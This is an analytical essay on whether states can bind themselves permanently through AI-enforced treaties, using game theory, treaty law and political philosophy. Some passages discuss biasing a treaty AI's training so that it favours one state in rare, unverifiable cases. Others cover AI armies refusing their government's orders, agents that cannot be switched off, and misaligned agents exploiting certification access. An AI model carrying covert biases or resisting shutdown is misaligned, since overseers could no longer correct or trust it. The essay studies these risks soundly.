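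Founding an order also differs from ruling it. In his pamphlet *What Is the Third Estate?* (1789), the French clergyman Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès separated the power to make a constitution from the powers that the constitution creates. In his view, a legislature has to obey the constitution, but the nation that made it can change it at any time. The founders of a treaty that rules out even renegotiation could use this founding power only once.

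Lycurgus, the legendary Spartan lawgiver, was such a founder. According to Plutarch, he made the Spartans swear to keep his laws unchanged until he returned from the oracle at Delphi, then starved himself to death so that they could never be free of their oath. The Spartans continued to live under the terms he had chosen, but he could no longer settle disputes or command an army.

The premise that picking permanent terms is what a sovereign does therefore combines the power to choose terms with the power to govern afterwards. Founders have the first but need not have the second. How much this matters depends on the treaty's scope. Founders who only ban one weapon leave every other question to governments, but those who divide all future resources may have decided more than most rulers ever do.

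Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi Party, proposed a different test in *Political Theology* (1922). He defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, meaning the power to declare an emergency and suspend the normal rules. By this test, the founders are not sovereign once they cannot suspend the treaty. But a body that could decide when the terms stop applying would be sovereign, even if it had no part in writing them.

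### Writing the text and training the treaty AI

A treaty AI might have this kind of power. Suppose the ten-state treaty requires every state to comply unless its "essential security interests" prevent it. The main world trade agreement has had an exception with this wording since 1947. The United States and Russia have argued that each state may judge for itself when the exception applies, but a World Trade Organization panel decided in 2019 that it could review such claims.

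If the treaty AI permanently accepted one state's claim to the exception, that state's payoff would rise from 6 to 9, and the others' would fall to 5. The AI would have moved the parties from one enforceable treaty to another without changing the text. Drafters can reduce this power by writing precise rules, but they often leave clauses vague because the parties could not agree on anything more exact.

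Whoever trains the AI would influence how it reads such clauses. Developers train AI models partly by giving them examples of good answers and rewarding similar ones, so the people who select the examples can favour one reading over another. Only a few countries have companies that can train the most capable models. A state without such a company might have to accept an interpreter its rivals built, even if it had participated fully in drafting the text.

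Forethought points out that when private parties use an AI as an arbiter, they also have to negotiate which model to use and how to word the question. States would face the same problem on a larger scale. Before the treaty took effect, they could agree on the right answers to a set of test cases. But each case would be another term to bargain over, with the same reasons to hold out for a better one. With fewer cases, the choices of the people who train the AI would matter more.

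Alternatively, each state could train its own interpreter. If the treaty required all ten interpreters to approve a penalty, a violator's own interpreter could block it. If a majority were enough, no single state could control the result, but any six could shape it by training their interpreters alike.

A government could also train a model to favour it only in rare cases that other governments were unlikely to test. Perfect verification would not expose this, because it shows only whether a state has breached the treaty, and the biased model would decide what counts as a breach.

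## Why would states accept terms they can never leave?

A state that can never leave a treaty is stuck with its negotiators' mistakes, including an interpreter that turns out to favour a rival. It might accept this because the treaty binds the rival too. That matters most when the rival is about to grow stronger and will soon have good reason to break any promise it makes today.

### Promises from a state on the rise

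War destroys things both sides want, so there is usually a settlement both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which at least one side would have an incentive to break the settlement later and the other side knows this.

Suppose two states share benefits worth 100 a year. A war would permanently destroy a tenth of the benefits and give the rest to the winner. Today each state has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 45 a year to each. From next year, one state's chance of winning will be 80 per cent. Fighting will then be worth 72 a year to that state, so its rival will have to concede 72 to keep the peace and will have only 28 left.

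To avoid an attack now, the rising state could offer its rival all 100 this year. The rival would still expect only 28 a year afterwards, so it would rather fight if its discount factor was above about 0.76. Both states would prefer a permanent equal split, which gives each 50 a year, to the 45 a year each expects from fighting. But nobody would believe the rising state's promise to keep to the split, because it could demand 72 from next year.

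Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition. If war destroys a fraction d of the benefits, and one state's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ, sufficiently patient states will fight when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

In the example, d is 0.1, so peace survives a rise of up to about 11 percentage points, but not a rise of 30. Powell found that the same mechanism explains wars over first-strike advantages, because a state that holds back gives its rival the chance to strike first.

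Better verification would not solve this problem, because in Fearon's model both states already know each other's strength and aims. The declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept", even if it does not expect to be invaded.

In 1914 German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have promised restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He claims only that this fear made Berlin more willing to risk war, not that it caused the First World War by itself. Similarly, Finland refused in 1939 to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

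A sudden lead in AI could create the same fear. Patell and Guest (2026) warn in *Demonstrating Restraint* that rivals may take extreme preventive action against the United States if its AI development seems threatening enough, even if AI could never give it the dominance they fear. They suggest the United States could demonstrate that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. Declaring this would probably not be enough, for the reason Fearon gives.

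An irrevocable treaty could make the promise credible, but a legal ban on leaving would not be enough. In the example, the rising state gives up 22 a year by keeping to an equal split. The penalties for breaking the treaty must therefore take at least 22 a year from it, and must still work after it has become stronger. A treaty AI with its own forces might be able to impose them. Or the rising state could give away some of its new strength. As Fearon notes, European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. A state that leads in AI could share chips or models for the same reason.

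### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

States may also want a binding treaty when they don't know which of them will come out ahead. In Forethought's example of two great powers, an even split guarantees each 5,000 units of resources, while a race for everything leaves the winner with 10,000 and the loser with 1.

Forethought assumes a logarithmic scale, on which winning is worth 4 and losing 0. A race at even odds is therefore worth 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units.

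If the first power's chance of winning is p, the smallest guaranteed amount it would accept instead of the gamble is 10^(4p) units, and the other power's is 10^(4(1−p)). The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after both have received these amounts.

| First power's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the other would accept | Surplus, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
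| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60.2% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 36.9% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 8.8% |

Both powers would accept an even split if p was between about 0.08 and 0.92. Outside that range, they could still agree on an unequal split.

The surplus tends to shrink as the two powers learn more. Suppose p is 0.5 today, and in a year it will be either 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. The average is still 0.5, but either way the surplus falls from 98 to 60 per cent of the total. Forethought proves that the expected surplus never rises with time, whatever the starting odds, as long as both powers update their estimates rationally on the same information.

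The leading power may still want to wait. Suppose its chance is 80 per cent and will soon become either 70 or 90, and that the powers would divide the surplus equally whenever they signed. The leader would get about 5,790 units by signing now, but waiting is worth about 6,090 to it. The other power would get about 4,210 now, and waiting is worth only 3,760 to it. Both would do better than by waiting if they instead signed today for 6,150 and 3,850. In practice, each might hold out for better terms and they could miss the opportunity.

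These results depend heavily on the logarithm. A power might instead value resources in proportion to their amount, for example because it has a moral goal that twice the resources would advance twice as far. If both powers did, the smallest shares they would accept would add up to 10,001 units, whatever their odds of winning the race. That is one more than they have to divide, because in this model the loser keeps a unit, so no deal could benefit both.

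A race would probably destroy something, which would give even these powers a reason to agree. If it destroyed a tenth of the prize, the surplus from agreeing would be 999 units. But the surplus would be the same at any odds, so the powers would lose nothing by waiting until just before the race was decided. Both would accept an even split only if p was between about 0.44 and 0.56.

If one power valued resources in proportion to their amount and the other by their logarithm, both would accept any deal that gave the first between 5,001 and 9,900 units instead of an even-odds race that used up no resources. The first power would get the larger share because it minded the risk less.

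The powers may also disagree about the odds. With logarithmic values, each could put its own chance of winning at 90 per cent and still accept an even split. With proportional values and a race that destroyed a tenth of the prize, either power would reject the split if it put its own chance above 56 per cent. Governments have never had to divide resources on this scale, so their past behaviour is weak evidence for which assumption fits them better.

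Early deals may also be fairer, because powers that don't know which of them will be stronger have less leverage over each other. Bostrom similarly suggests that a singleton set up in advance could share benefits more equally than one created by a technological winner.

### The value of waiting

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued for keeping options open, using the example of land that an owner could preserve or irreversibly develop. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument. If the benefits of each choice will become clearer later, preserving the land now has extra value because the owner can still choose either use after learning more. This option value is the expected benefit of choosing after learning, minus the expected benefit of choosing in advance. It is never negative, and it does not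 depend on the owner disliking risk.

In the ten-state game, suppose the states think there is a 60 per cent chance that the pollutant does the harm they fear. Under full compliance, each state gains 6 per period if it does and loses 4 per period if it is harmless. The states will learn which is true after one period, and their discount factor is 0.9.

If the states sign a permanent treaty now, each gets 2 a period on average, worth 20 in total. If they wait one period and sign only if the pollutant is harmful, each gets nothing at first and then 3.6 a period on average, worth 32.4 today. If they had to decide now, those later periods would be worth only 18, so the option value is 14.4. By waiting, each state gives up the 2 it would have received in the first period, for a net gain of 12.4. A treaty they could cancel after one period would be worth even more, 34.4.

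However, the states may not get a second chance to sign. If they become unable to agree after one period with probability q, waiting is worth 32.4(1 − q), which exceeds 20 only if q is below about 38 per cent. If failure to agree also led to a war in which each state lost 50, waiting would be better only if q were below about 15 per cent. A rapid shift in power could easily raise q above these limits.

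Waiting is also useless if it teaches the states nothing, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out. According to Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whatever the decision maker does. But the states might discover a treaty's problems only by trying it, in which case a temporary version would teach them more than delay. If they all stopped using the pollutant permanently, however, they might never find out that it was harmless.

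Governments may also be wrong about what they want. Forethought distinguishes regretting a fair bet that one lost from discovering that one reasoned poorly when making it. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums. Leaders who relied on AI advice they did not understand could make a similar mistake with their country's share of space. But a government that fears its successors will have worse values might want a permanent treaty to restrain them, since option value is a reason to wait only if the people who choose later will choose better.

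A mistake would be hardest to correct if the treaty created a singleton, because no rivals could overtake it. Bostrom points out that it would also have no neighbours to intervene or invade if its government became disastrous, or to serve as a model for reformers. He thinks a singleton with good enough surveillance and other security technology might suppress every internal challenge and last forever.

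How far a treaty removes these correctives depends on its terms. If ten states ban one pollutant, they can still learn from one another about taxes and schools, though they have no country outside the ban to compare themselves with. A treaty that prescribed one way of life for everyone would remove nearly all such comparisons, but one that divided resources between two powers could preserve them, since each would run its own society. In Forethought's model, the alternative to dividing resources is a single winner with no rivals to correct it, so the danger of a bad singleton is a reason to sign the treaty.

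### Which safeguards fit an irrevocable treaty

Forethought proposes several safeguards for early deals, mostly with private individuals in mind. One requires the parties to pass a test showing that they understand what they are signing. States could adapt this by requiring their legislatures to approve the text twice, several years apart. This happens before the treaty takes effect, so it is compatible even with a treaty that nobody can renegotiate. But it takes time, which may be scarce if power is shifting.

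A cap would limit how much anyone can commit. Forethought gives the example of 10 per cent of a person's eventual claim on future resources. An irrevocable treaty can contain a cap from the start, and the parties may give up less than one would expect by agreeing to it. Suppose the two powers in the model guaranteed each other 500 units and competed for the remaining 9,000, so that the winner had 9,500 and the loser 500. If each valued resources logarithmically and had an even chance of winning, this deal would be as good to each as a guaranteed 2,180 units, compared with 100 without a deal. The winner would still have to honour the loser's 500 units when it could easily take them.

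Rules for voiding a treaty are harder to reconcile with a permanent promise. Courts already cancel contracts signed under duress or by mistake, though not usually because someone showed poor judgement. Forethought suggests that the parties could let a future AI model void a deal if it finds the deal was badly conceived. No party could trigger this alone, so it would not count as withdrawal. But a state that had become stronger would gain from such a ruling and press for one. The model would therefore have to consider only what the parties could have known when they signed. Its power to end the treaty would also resemble the power to decide on the exception, which Schmitt attributed to the sovereign.

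States may not need a permanent treaty to prevent a war. In the example of the rising state, the declining state would get 45 a year from fighting now. It would accept a treaty that nobody could leave for a fixed term, with 50 a year during the term and 28 a year afterwards, if the term was long enough to make the treaty worth more than fighting. The term would have to be 29 years with a discount factor of 0.95, and about 148 years with a discount factor of 0.99.

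Forethought notes that the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, which may have made it easier to sign. But if two powers knew their treaty would soon expire, they might race to be the stronger one when negotiating the next, and the treaty might then collapse early.

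## Can a state give up its right to withdraw?

A treaty can forbid withdrawal, but that doesn't stop a government from abandoning it. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) explains that a state which tries to leave without a valid ground remains a party, so its later failures to comply are breaches. The other members may respond as they would to any violation, whereas they would have no legal complaint against a state that had left lawfully.

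### What treaty law permits

Most of the rules come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The United States has never ratified it but has repeatedly said it reflects existing customary law.

Under Article 54, a state may withdraw in whatever way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Drafters can rule out the first by omitting an exit clause. Ruling out withdrawal by consent is harder, because the parties could later agree to lift the ban.

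Under Article 56, a party may withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. Lawyers still dispute whether this presumption against withdrawal reflects customary law. Some regard withdrawal as an inherent right of states, while others think it conflicts with the principle that states must keep their agreements. According to Helfer, even defenders of an inherent right accept that a state can waive it expressly. A state can therefore legally give up its ordinary right to withdraw by signing a treaty that plainly forbids withdrawal.

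Few treaties take away a state's right to withdraw. Helfer gives the example of a 1934 treaty between the United States and Cuba, which keeps the lease of Guantánamo Bay in force until both governments agree to change or end it, or the United States abandons its naval station there. Cuba's government has demanded the land back for decades, but it has no lawful way to end the lease alone.

Article 60 covers material breach, meaning an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If one of ten states does this, the other nine can expel it or end the treaty, but only by unanimous agreement. A state specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If the breach radically changes every party's position, as secret rearmament under a disarmament treaty might, any of the nine can suspend its own obligations. None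 of them can use Article 60 to withdraw permanently on its own.

A treaty's own provisions on breach take precedence over Article 60, so drafters can replace it with their own penalties. They might want to, because a state that lawfully suspended a disarmament treaty could rearm and never return to compliance. But a treaty that ruled out suspension without putting an effective penalty in its place could leave nine disarmed states facing one that had cheated.

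Article 62 is the hardest to exclude. It lets a state withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances if the parties did not foresee the change, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused, or use Article 62 to escape a treaty that establishes a boundary.

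The International Court of Justice reads these conditions narrowly. In a 1977 treaty, Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build dams on the Danube. Hungary later argued that political change, falling profitability and new environmental knowledge justified ending the treaty. The court rejected this in 1997, partly because the treaty's own articles let the parties take new knowledge into account.

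Drafters could therefore list the changes they can imagine and state that the treaty will survive them, since the parties could not later call those changes unforeseen. It is less clear whether they can exclude Article 62 for changes that nobody imagined. Under Article 45, a state loses the right to invoke Article 60 or 62 if it agrees, once it knows the facts, that the treaty remains in force. The convention has no such rule for a waiver made in advance. One argument for allowing it is that Article 62 is not a peremptory norm, a rule such as the ban on genocide from which no treaty may depart. An argument against is that nobody can meaningfully consent to bear a change they did not foresee.

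Article 61 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party withdraw if an object indispensable for carrying out the treaty is permanently destroyed, unless the party's own breach caused the destruction. If a disaster wiped out every copy of the AI that runs a treaty, the members might therefore be able to leave lawfully.

### How often states leave

States seldom withdraw from treaties. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. At least one member had withdrawn from only 191 (3.5 per cent) of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945. The share was 14 per cent among treaties from the first five years after the Second World War, perhaps because some had become outdated.

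Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* counts 572 withdrawals from treaties between 1945 and 2010, against 74,255 ratifications. It includes only cases in which one state leaves while the others remain bound. A newer study, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), reports 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no recent increase. About half of the states that left later returned.

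Until recently, states rarely withdrew from arms treaties. BSS's *Walkouts on global disarmament treaties* (2025), citing an AFP analysis, reports that states had formally withdrawn from multilateral arms treaties five times in the UN's eighty years, three of them by Russia since 2021. Within a year of that report, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the convention banning anti-personnel mines because of the threat from Russia.

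Helfer's figures do not show how well a ban on withdrawal works, because he left out treaties that forbid withdrawal or have no clause on it. He does describe states that left organisations when they had no clear right to leave. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s. All of them returned within a few years and accepted the organisations' description of their absence as a pause in participation. Some lawyers take this as evidence that the withdrawals were unlawful. Helfer suggests it may instead show that ruling out withdrawal is a poor way to promote cooperation.

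Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that states whose power is declining are more likely to leave, because they expect their bargaining position to worsen. This seems to conflict with the commitment problem, in which other states fear that a rising state will break its promises, but a rising state in an ordinary organisation can wait and negotiate better terms. A treaty closed to renegotiation would remove that option, so breaking the treaty might be the only way for the state to profit from its new strength.

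Governments also use the right to withdraw as leverage. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of threats to leave never lead to withdrawal. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, obtained lower postal costs and then dropped the threat. A state that gives up its right to withdraw loses this leverage.

Leaving a treaty can damage a state's relations with the other members. Schmidt found that over the following seven years, those members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with the departing state than they otherwise would have. States outside the treaty did not react in the same way. The penalty is modest, and a government with a strong reason to leave would probably accept it.

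Helfer compares an exit clause to insurance. The clause lets states sign before they are sure that a treaty will benefit them, and it may let them promise more. A ban on withdrawal would deter governments that were not serious about complying from joining, but it would also deter some serious but cautious ones.

### Law, price and means

A state may stay in a treaty because the law forbids it to leave, because leaving would harm it too much, or because it physically cannot leave. Many discussions of "irrevocable" commitments do not distinguish between these reasons.

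The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights relies mainly on law to keep states from leaving. It has no exit clause. In August 1997, after a UN body criticised its human rights record, North Korea announced that it was withdrawing from the covenant. Two months later the Human Rights Committee, which monitors compliance, concluded in *General Comment 26 (61)* that no party can withdraw.

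The committee pointed out that the covenant lets a state withdraw its consent to one complaints procedure, and that a protocol adopted at the same time allows denunciation. It inferred that the drafters had deliberately omitted a general exit clause. It also reasoned that the covenant's rights belong to the people living in a state's territory, so a government cannot take those rights away by leaving. North Korea remained a party and resumed reporting to the committee in 2000, but its people did not gain the freedoms the covenant promises.

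The NPT, by contrast, lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and said that only one day remained. The other parties never settled whether this was valid. After North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, the UN Security Council demanded that it retract its withdrawal and imposed sanctions. North Korea disregarded both the covenant, which it could not lawfully leave, and the NPT, which it perhaps could, because it was willing to accept the consequences.

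If leaving an agreement would be damaging enough, a state may stay even when nobody would stop it from leaving. When eleven EU countries adopted the euro in 1999, the EU fixed its value against their old currencies "irrevocably". EU law has had a procedure for leaving the Union since 2009, but it has none for leaving the euro while staying in the Union. A member's parliament could still pass a law creating a new currency, but people would know in advance. If they expected the new currency to lose 40 per cent of its value, they would move their savings abroad first, and the country's banks might collapse before the new notes were ready.

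Greece came close to leaving the euro in 2015. The government closed the banks for three weeks and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. Greek voters rejected the creditors' conditions in a referendum, but about a week later their government accepted a similar programme rather than risk leaving. Germany's finance ministry had suggested that Greece leave for at least five years, so the euro's lack of an exit clause was probably not the main obstacle to leaving.

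A penalty deters a state from leaving a treaty only while it exceeds the benefits of leaving. In the earlier example, a rising state with an 80 per cent chance of winning a war lost 22 a year by accepting an equal split, so a penalty of 25 a year would be enough. If its chance of winning later rose to 90 per cent, it would lose 31 a year, and the same penalty would fail. Even if the benefits of leaving had only a 1 per cent chance of exceeding the penalty each year, independent of other years, the chance of this happening at least once would be 63 per cent over a century and nearly 100 per cent over a thousand years.

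The American states declared in the Articles of Confederation, which took effect in 1781, that their union "shall be perpetual". The Constitution soon replaced the Articles and does not call the union perpetual. In 1860 and 1861, eleven southern states claimed a right to secede. The federal government denied that they had one, but it had to win a war that killed more than 600,000 people to keep them in the union. In *Texas v. White* (1869), the Supreme Court ruled that secession had been void all along, partly because the Articles had made the union perpetual, much as lawyers had argued before the war. The court added that a state could leave only through revolution or with the consent of the other states.

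### An army that will not help its government leave

The southern states could fight because their soldiers obeyed them. A government whose army and police consisted of treaty-following AI agents might be unable to fight. It could announce that it was leaving, but if the treaty forbade withdrawal, its own forces would refuse any order that breached the terms. The government would then have lost both the right and the means to leave, without a foreign invasion. A revolution might not help either, because the agents would refuse the same orders from a new government.

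*Treaty-Following AI* leaves open when and how such treaties should allow withdrawal. If they do, AI agents bound by them will have to judge whether their own government has left validly. A North Korean agent bound by the NPT in January 2003 would have had to decide whether the notice period that had nearly run out in 1993 still counted. If it did, the agent could have helped build a bomb two days later; otherwise, it would have refused for at least another three months.

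According to the article, states will probably keep the power to stop their agents at a moment's notice. A government whose AI army refused to break the treaty could switch it off, but would then have no army. To leave the treaty by force, it would have to recruit human soldiers or build new AI systems that ignored the treaty before the other parties could intervene. Leaving by force would therefore be physically impossible only while the state had no substitute for its machines. The parties could make building a substitute a breach of the treaty, which perfect verification would reveal at once.

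Even if a treaty is written to be permanent, a government would have another opportunity to withdraw each time it replaced its agents with newer models. The article suggests that the parties could certify models and lock them against changes, but a state would not want to rely on outdated agents for ever. The parties could instead have treaty-following agents make sure that each new generation also follows the treaty. The article warns that most states might refuse to give agents the access and authority this requires, and that misaligned agents could exploit it.

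### Whether such a state is still sovereign

In 1921 Germany refused to let the *Wimbledon*, a British steamship carrying munitions for Poland, through the Kiel Canal, although the Treaty of Versailles required it to keep the canal open. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against Germany in 1923. It reasoned that the right to take on treaty obligations is part of sovereignty, so a state that takes one on does not abandon its sovereignty. The commitment problem supports this view, because a rising state can gain from being able to bind itself.

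The opposing view is that a sovereign must be able to change its mind. Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that whoever can bind can also release, so a person who is bound only to himself is not bound at all. If a state cannot release itself, something else must bind it. Germany could still break the obligation the court upheld, and did so in 1936 by repudiating the Versailles rules on the canal. A state could not do this if its forces followed the treaty.

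In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked whether a parliament that can make any law can make one that its successors cannot repeal. He distinguished two kinds of unlimited power. A parliament with "continuing" power cannot bind later parliaments, because each is as free as the first. A parliament with "self-embracing" power can bind them, but it uses up some of that power by doing so. Both ideas are coherent, and Hart thought that which one fits a country depends on the rules its officials actually accept. Treaty law is closer to the self-embracing kind, since a new government inherits its predecessors' treaties, but voters who elect a government to leave a treaty assume that its power is continuing.

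A state can use its sovereignty to sign an irrevocable treaty and be less sovereign afterwards. How much sovereignty it loses depends on the treaty's scope. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill accepted that people may bind themselves by contract but not that they may sell themselves into slavery, because that would end the freedom that justified letting them choose. Similarly, a state that permanently gives up control of its army, taxes and borders is closer to Mill's slave than a state that gives up only a weapon.

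It is also unclear whether anyone gains the power that a state gives up. If ten states install agents that refuse to build a certain weapon, none of the ten gains the authority to permit it, so the power to decide seems to disappear. But where the terms are vague, that power passes to whoever trains the agents or can overrule them.

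## What stops all the parties from rewriting the treaty together?

A ban on withdrawal keeps one state from leaving while the others stay bound, but it may not stop ten states that all want new terms, since none of them would object. Parties sometimes need to make joint changes, but the power to make them can weaken a treaty that has no outside enforcer. Such a treaty depends on the threat of punishment, and after a breach every party may prefer to cancel the punishment. A state that expects the others to cancel its punishment has little reason to comply.

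### The temptation to forgive

Under Friedman's strategy, a single breach in the ten-state game leads all ten states to breach forever. Suppose one state breaches and then proposes that everyone overlook it and go on as before. All ten states, including the nine it cheated, would get 6 per period by accepting and nothing by refusing. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubted that players who can talk to each other would carry out the threat of permanent breach. If they think cooperation can work, they are unlikely to abandon it permanently because one of them cheated once.

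Farrell and Maskin proposed a test for threats that would survive such talks. It applies to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a plan for how play continues after every possible history. No single player can gain by departing from the plan after any of those histories. The plan is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is better for every player than another. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray independently arrived at the same condition and called it internal consistency. Friedman's strategy fails the test because, after a breach, all ten states would rather return to the part of the plan in which they all comply.

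A plan in which everyone always breaches the treaty passes the weak test, because it contains no better continuation for the players to switch to. Farrell and Maskin therefore also defined a strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium, in which no continuation is worse for everyone than some other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. Some games have no such equilibrium. The theory is also less settled than the folk theorem. In *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found an error in the proof of which outcomes pass the weak test, and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* calls the subject a longstanding challenge.

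Two states can often find a punishment that they won't both agree to skip. Suppose that complying lowers a state's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so each gets 2 when both comply. After a breach, the offender must comply for one period while the victim breaches. The victim gets 3 in that period, so it won't agree to skip the punishment. The offender accepts −1 for that period because both states then return to 2 per period. The punishment deters a breach if the discount factor δ is at least 1/3, the same threshold as for permanent mutual breach.

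With ten states, the same punishment fails. If the offender complies alone while the other nine breach, the offender gets −3 and each of the nine gets 1. If they cancel the punishment, each of the ten gets 6, so all ten prefer to cancel it. The punishers mostly hurt one another, because each loses the benefit of the other eight's compliance.

A smaller group could carry out this punishment. In a treaty with k members, each punisher gets 1, and would get k − 4 if the group forgave the offender. The punishers have no reason to forgive as long as 1 ≥ k − 4, so the treaty can have at most five members. A five-member treaty holds if δ is at least 0.75, but each member then gets only 1 per period, while the five states outside get 5.

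The economist Scott Barrett brought this idea into the study of environmental treaties in 1994. In *A Theory of Full International Cooperation* (1999), he proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation this way, though the number depends on the problem. If each complier still gives 1 to everyone but compliance costs 1.5, two states can sustain an agreement but three cannot. If compliance costs 199, two hundred states can sustain one, but each gains only 1. In this model, an agreement can include nearly every country only when it does little good.

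Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, an earlier version of the article, also argued that the main obstacle is free-riding rather than cheating by members. The worst a member can do to the others is behave as if it had left, so a threat that deters leaving also deters lesser violations. Even when he assumed that states always keep the agreements they sign, usually no more of them could cooperate. A treaty AI that made every member comply might therefore not enlarge the treaty, because states could still refuse to join. Barrett pointed to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, which nearly every country has joined and which restricts trade with non-members.

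Helland and Hovi (2004), in *The Theory of Full International Cooperation*, tested these predictions in the laboratory. They examined whether more people cooperate when cooperating costs more, and whether the number who cooperate stays the same in larger groups. They designed their experiment to match Barrett's assumptions closely, but found very little support for either prediction. The limit of five members therefore applies to parties that calculate as the model assumes, and AI agents may fit that assumption better than people do.

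### Punishing with fewer states

The ten states could keep everyone in the treaty by asking less of each member. *Literature Review of Repeated Game Analyses on International Environmental Agreements* (Fujita and Takashima, 2016) describes a "consensus treaty" that Barrett proposed in 2002. In the ten-state game, each state would make 37.5 per cent of the full effort and get 2.25 per period instead of 6. After a breach, the offender would make the full effort for one period while the others cut theirs from 37.5 to 25 per cent. The punishers would still get 2.25, so they would have no reason to forgive the offender.

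The states could instead keep the full effort and limit how many of them punish. Under a strategy Froyn and Hovi proposed in 2008, a fixed number of states respond to a violation by breaching the treaty for one period, while the offender and everyone else comply. Then they all return to full compliance.

| States that punish | Each punisher gets | The offender and the other compliers each get | Result |
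|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 3 | Too mild to deter a breach at any δ below 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | Deters a breach if δ is at least 0.75 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | The punishers would rather forgive |
| 9 | 1 | −3 | All ten would rather forgive |

The number of punishers must be exactly four. An offender gains 3 now and loses 4 in the next period, so deterrence requires 4δ ≥ 3. The punishers get 6 whether they punish or forgive, so forgiveness would not make everyone better off. This tie comes from the round numbers. If compliance cost 4.5, punishers would get 6 by punishing and 5.5 by forgiving.

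The treaty must also specify which four states punish an offender. According to Fujita and Takashima, Asheim and colleagues studied a two-region version in 2006, in which only states in the offender's own region respond. If the ten states form two groups of five, the offender's four neighbours punish it and the other group carries on as usual. This doubles the number of states that can take part, so all ten can join.

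In *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (2009), Asheim and Holtsmark let each country choose any level of emissions, rather than only whether to cut. They found that a treaty can include every country and still require efficient cuts if the discount factor is high enough, meaning that countries give enough weight to the future.

Fast detection makes this easier, and perfect verification removes delays in detection. If the ten states took two periods to notice a breach, the offender would gain 3 in each, and a one-period punishment with a loss of 4 could not deter even the most patient state. Fujita and Takashima note that under the Kyoto Protocol, whose first commitment period lasted five years, the other parties would have learned of a violation no earlier than two to three years after that period ended.

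However, the punishment is wasteful. It lowers the ten states' total payoff from 60 to 36 for a period, and five of the six states that lose from it did nothing wrong. Those six could pay the four punishers to forgive the offender, and all ten would gain. Farrell and Maskin were not convinced that their test was the right one for more than two players, for the related reason that some of the players might strike a deal among themselves.

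Deposits would be harder to bargain away if they passed from the offender to the other states. If the treaty AI took 9 from an offender and gave 1 to each of the nine others, any refund would cost the other states exactly what the offender gained, so the parties as a group would gain nothing by cancelling the penalty.

The states could also let any one of them insist on the original terms at any time. Farrell and Maskin describe work by Peter DeMarzo and Geir Asheim in which the first agreement keeps this kind of force. In Asheim's version, a state that forgives an offender takes a risk, because the other side can cheat during the truce and then demand a return to the original plan, which does not punish that cheating. States that foresee this do not forgive the offender.

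### Who could switch the machine off?

A treaty AI could remove the temptation to forgive by carrying out punishments whatever the parties wanted. Friedman's threat would then work again, and states would comply with a δ as low as 1/3. The parties therefore have a reason to give up the power to change their minds together. But they may be unable to do so without creating a ruler:

1. Either the parties acting together can change the treaty AI or switch it off, or they cannot.
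2. If they can, they can also rewrite the treaty, so it is not irrevocable in the strong sense.
3. If they cannot, the treaty AI has final authority over all of them and nobody else can enforce anything against it, so it is a sovereign.
4. Therefore, a treaty that is irrevocable in the strong sense has a sovereign.

Switching the machine off can be easy or hard, but the opening premise treats "can" as all or nothing. Ten governments might need only ten signatures, or they might have to shut down their power grids for a year or win a war. The premise also assumes that the treaty needs a machine that keeps running, which is not always true. If ten states destroy the last samples of a virus, a later vote cannot restore them, and no machine has to keep enforcing the decision. But few treaties can achieve their purpose in a single act, and even in this case someone might later rebuild the virus.

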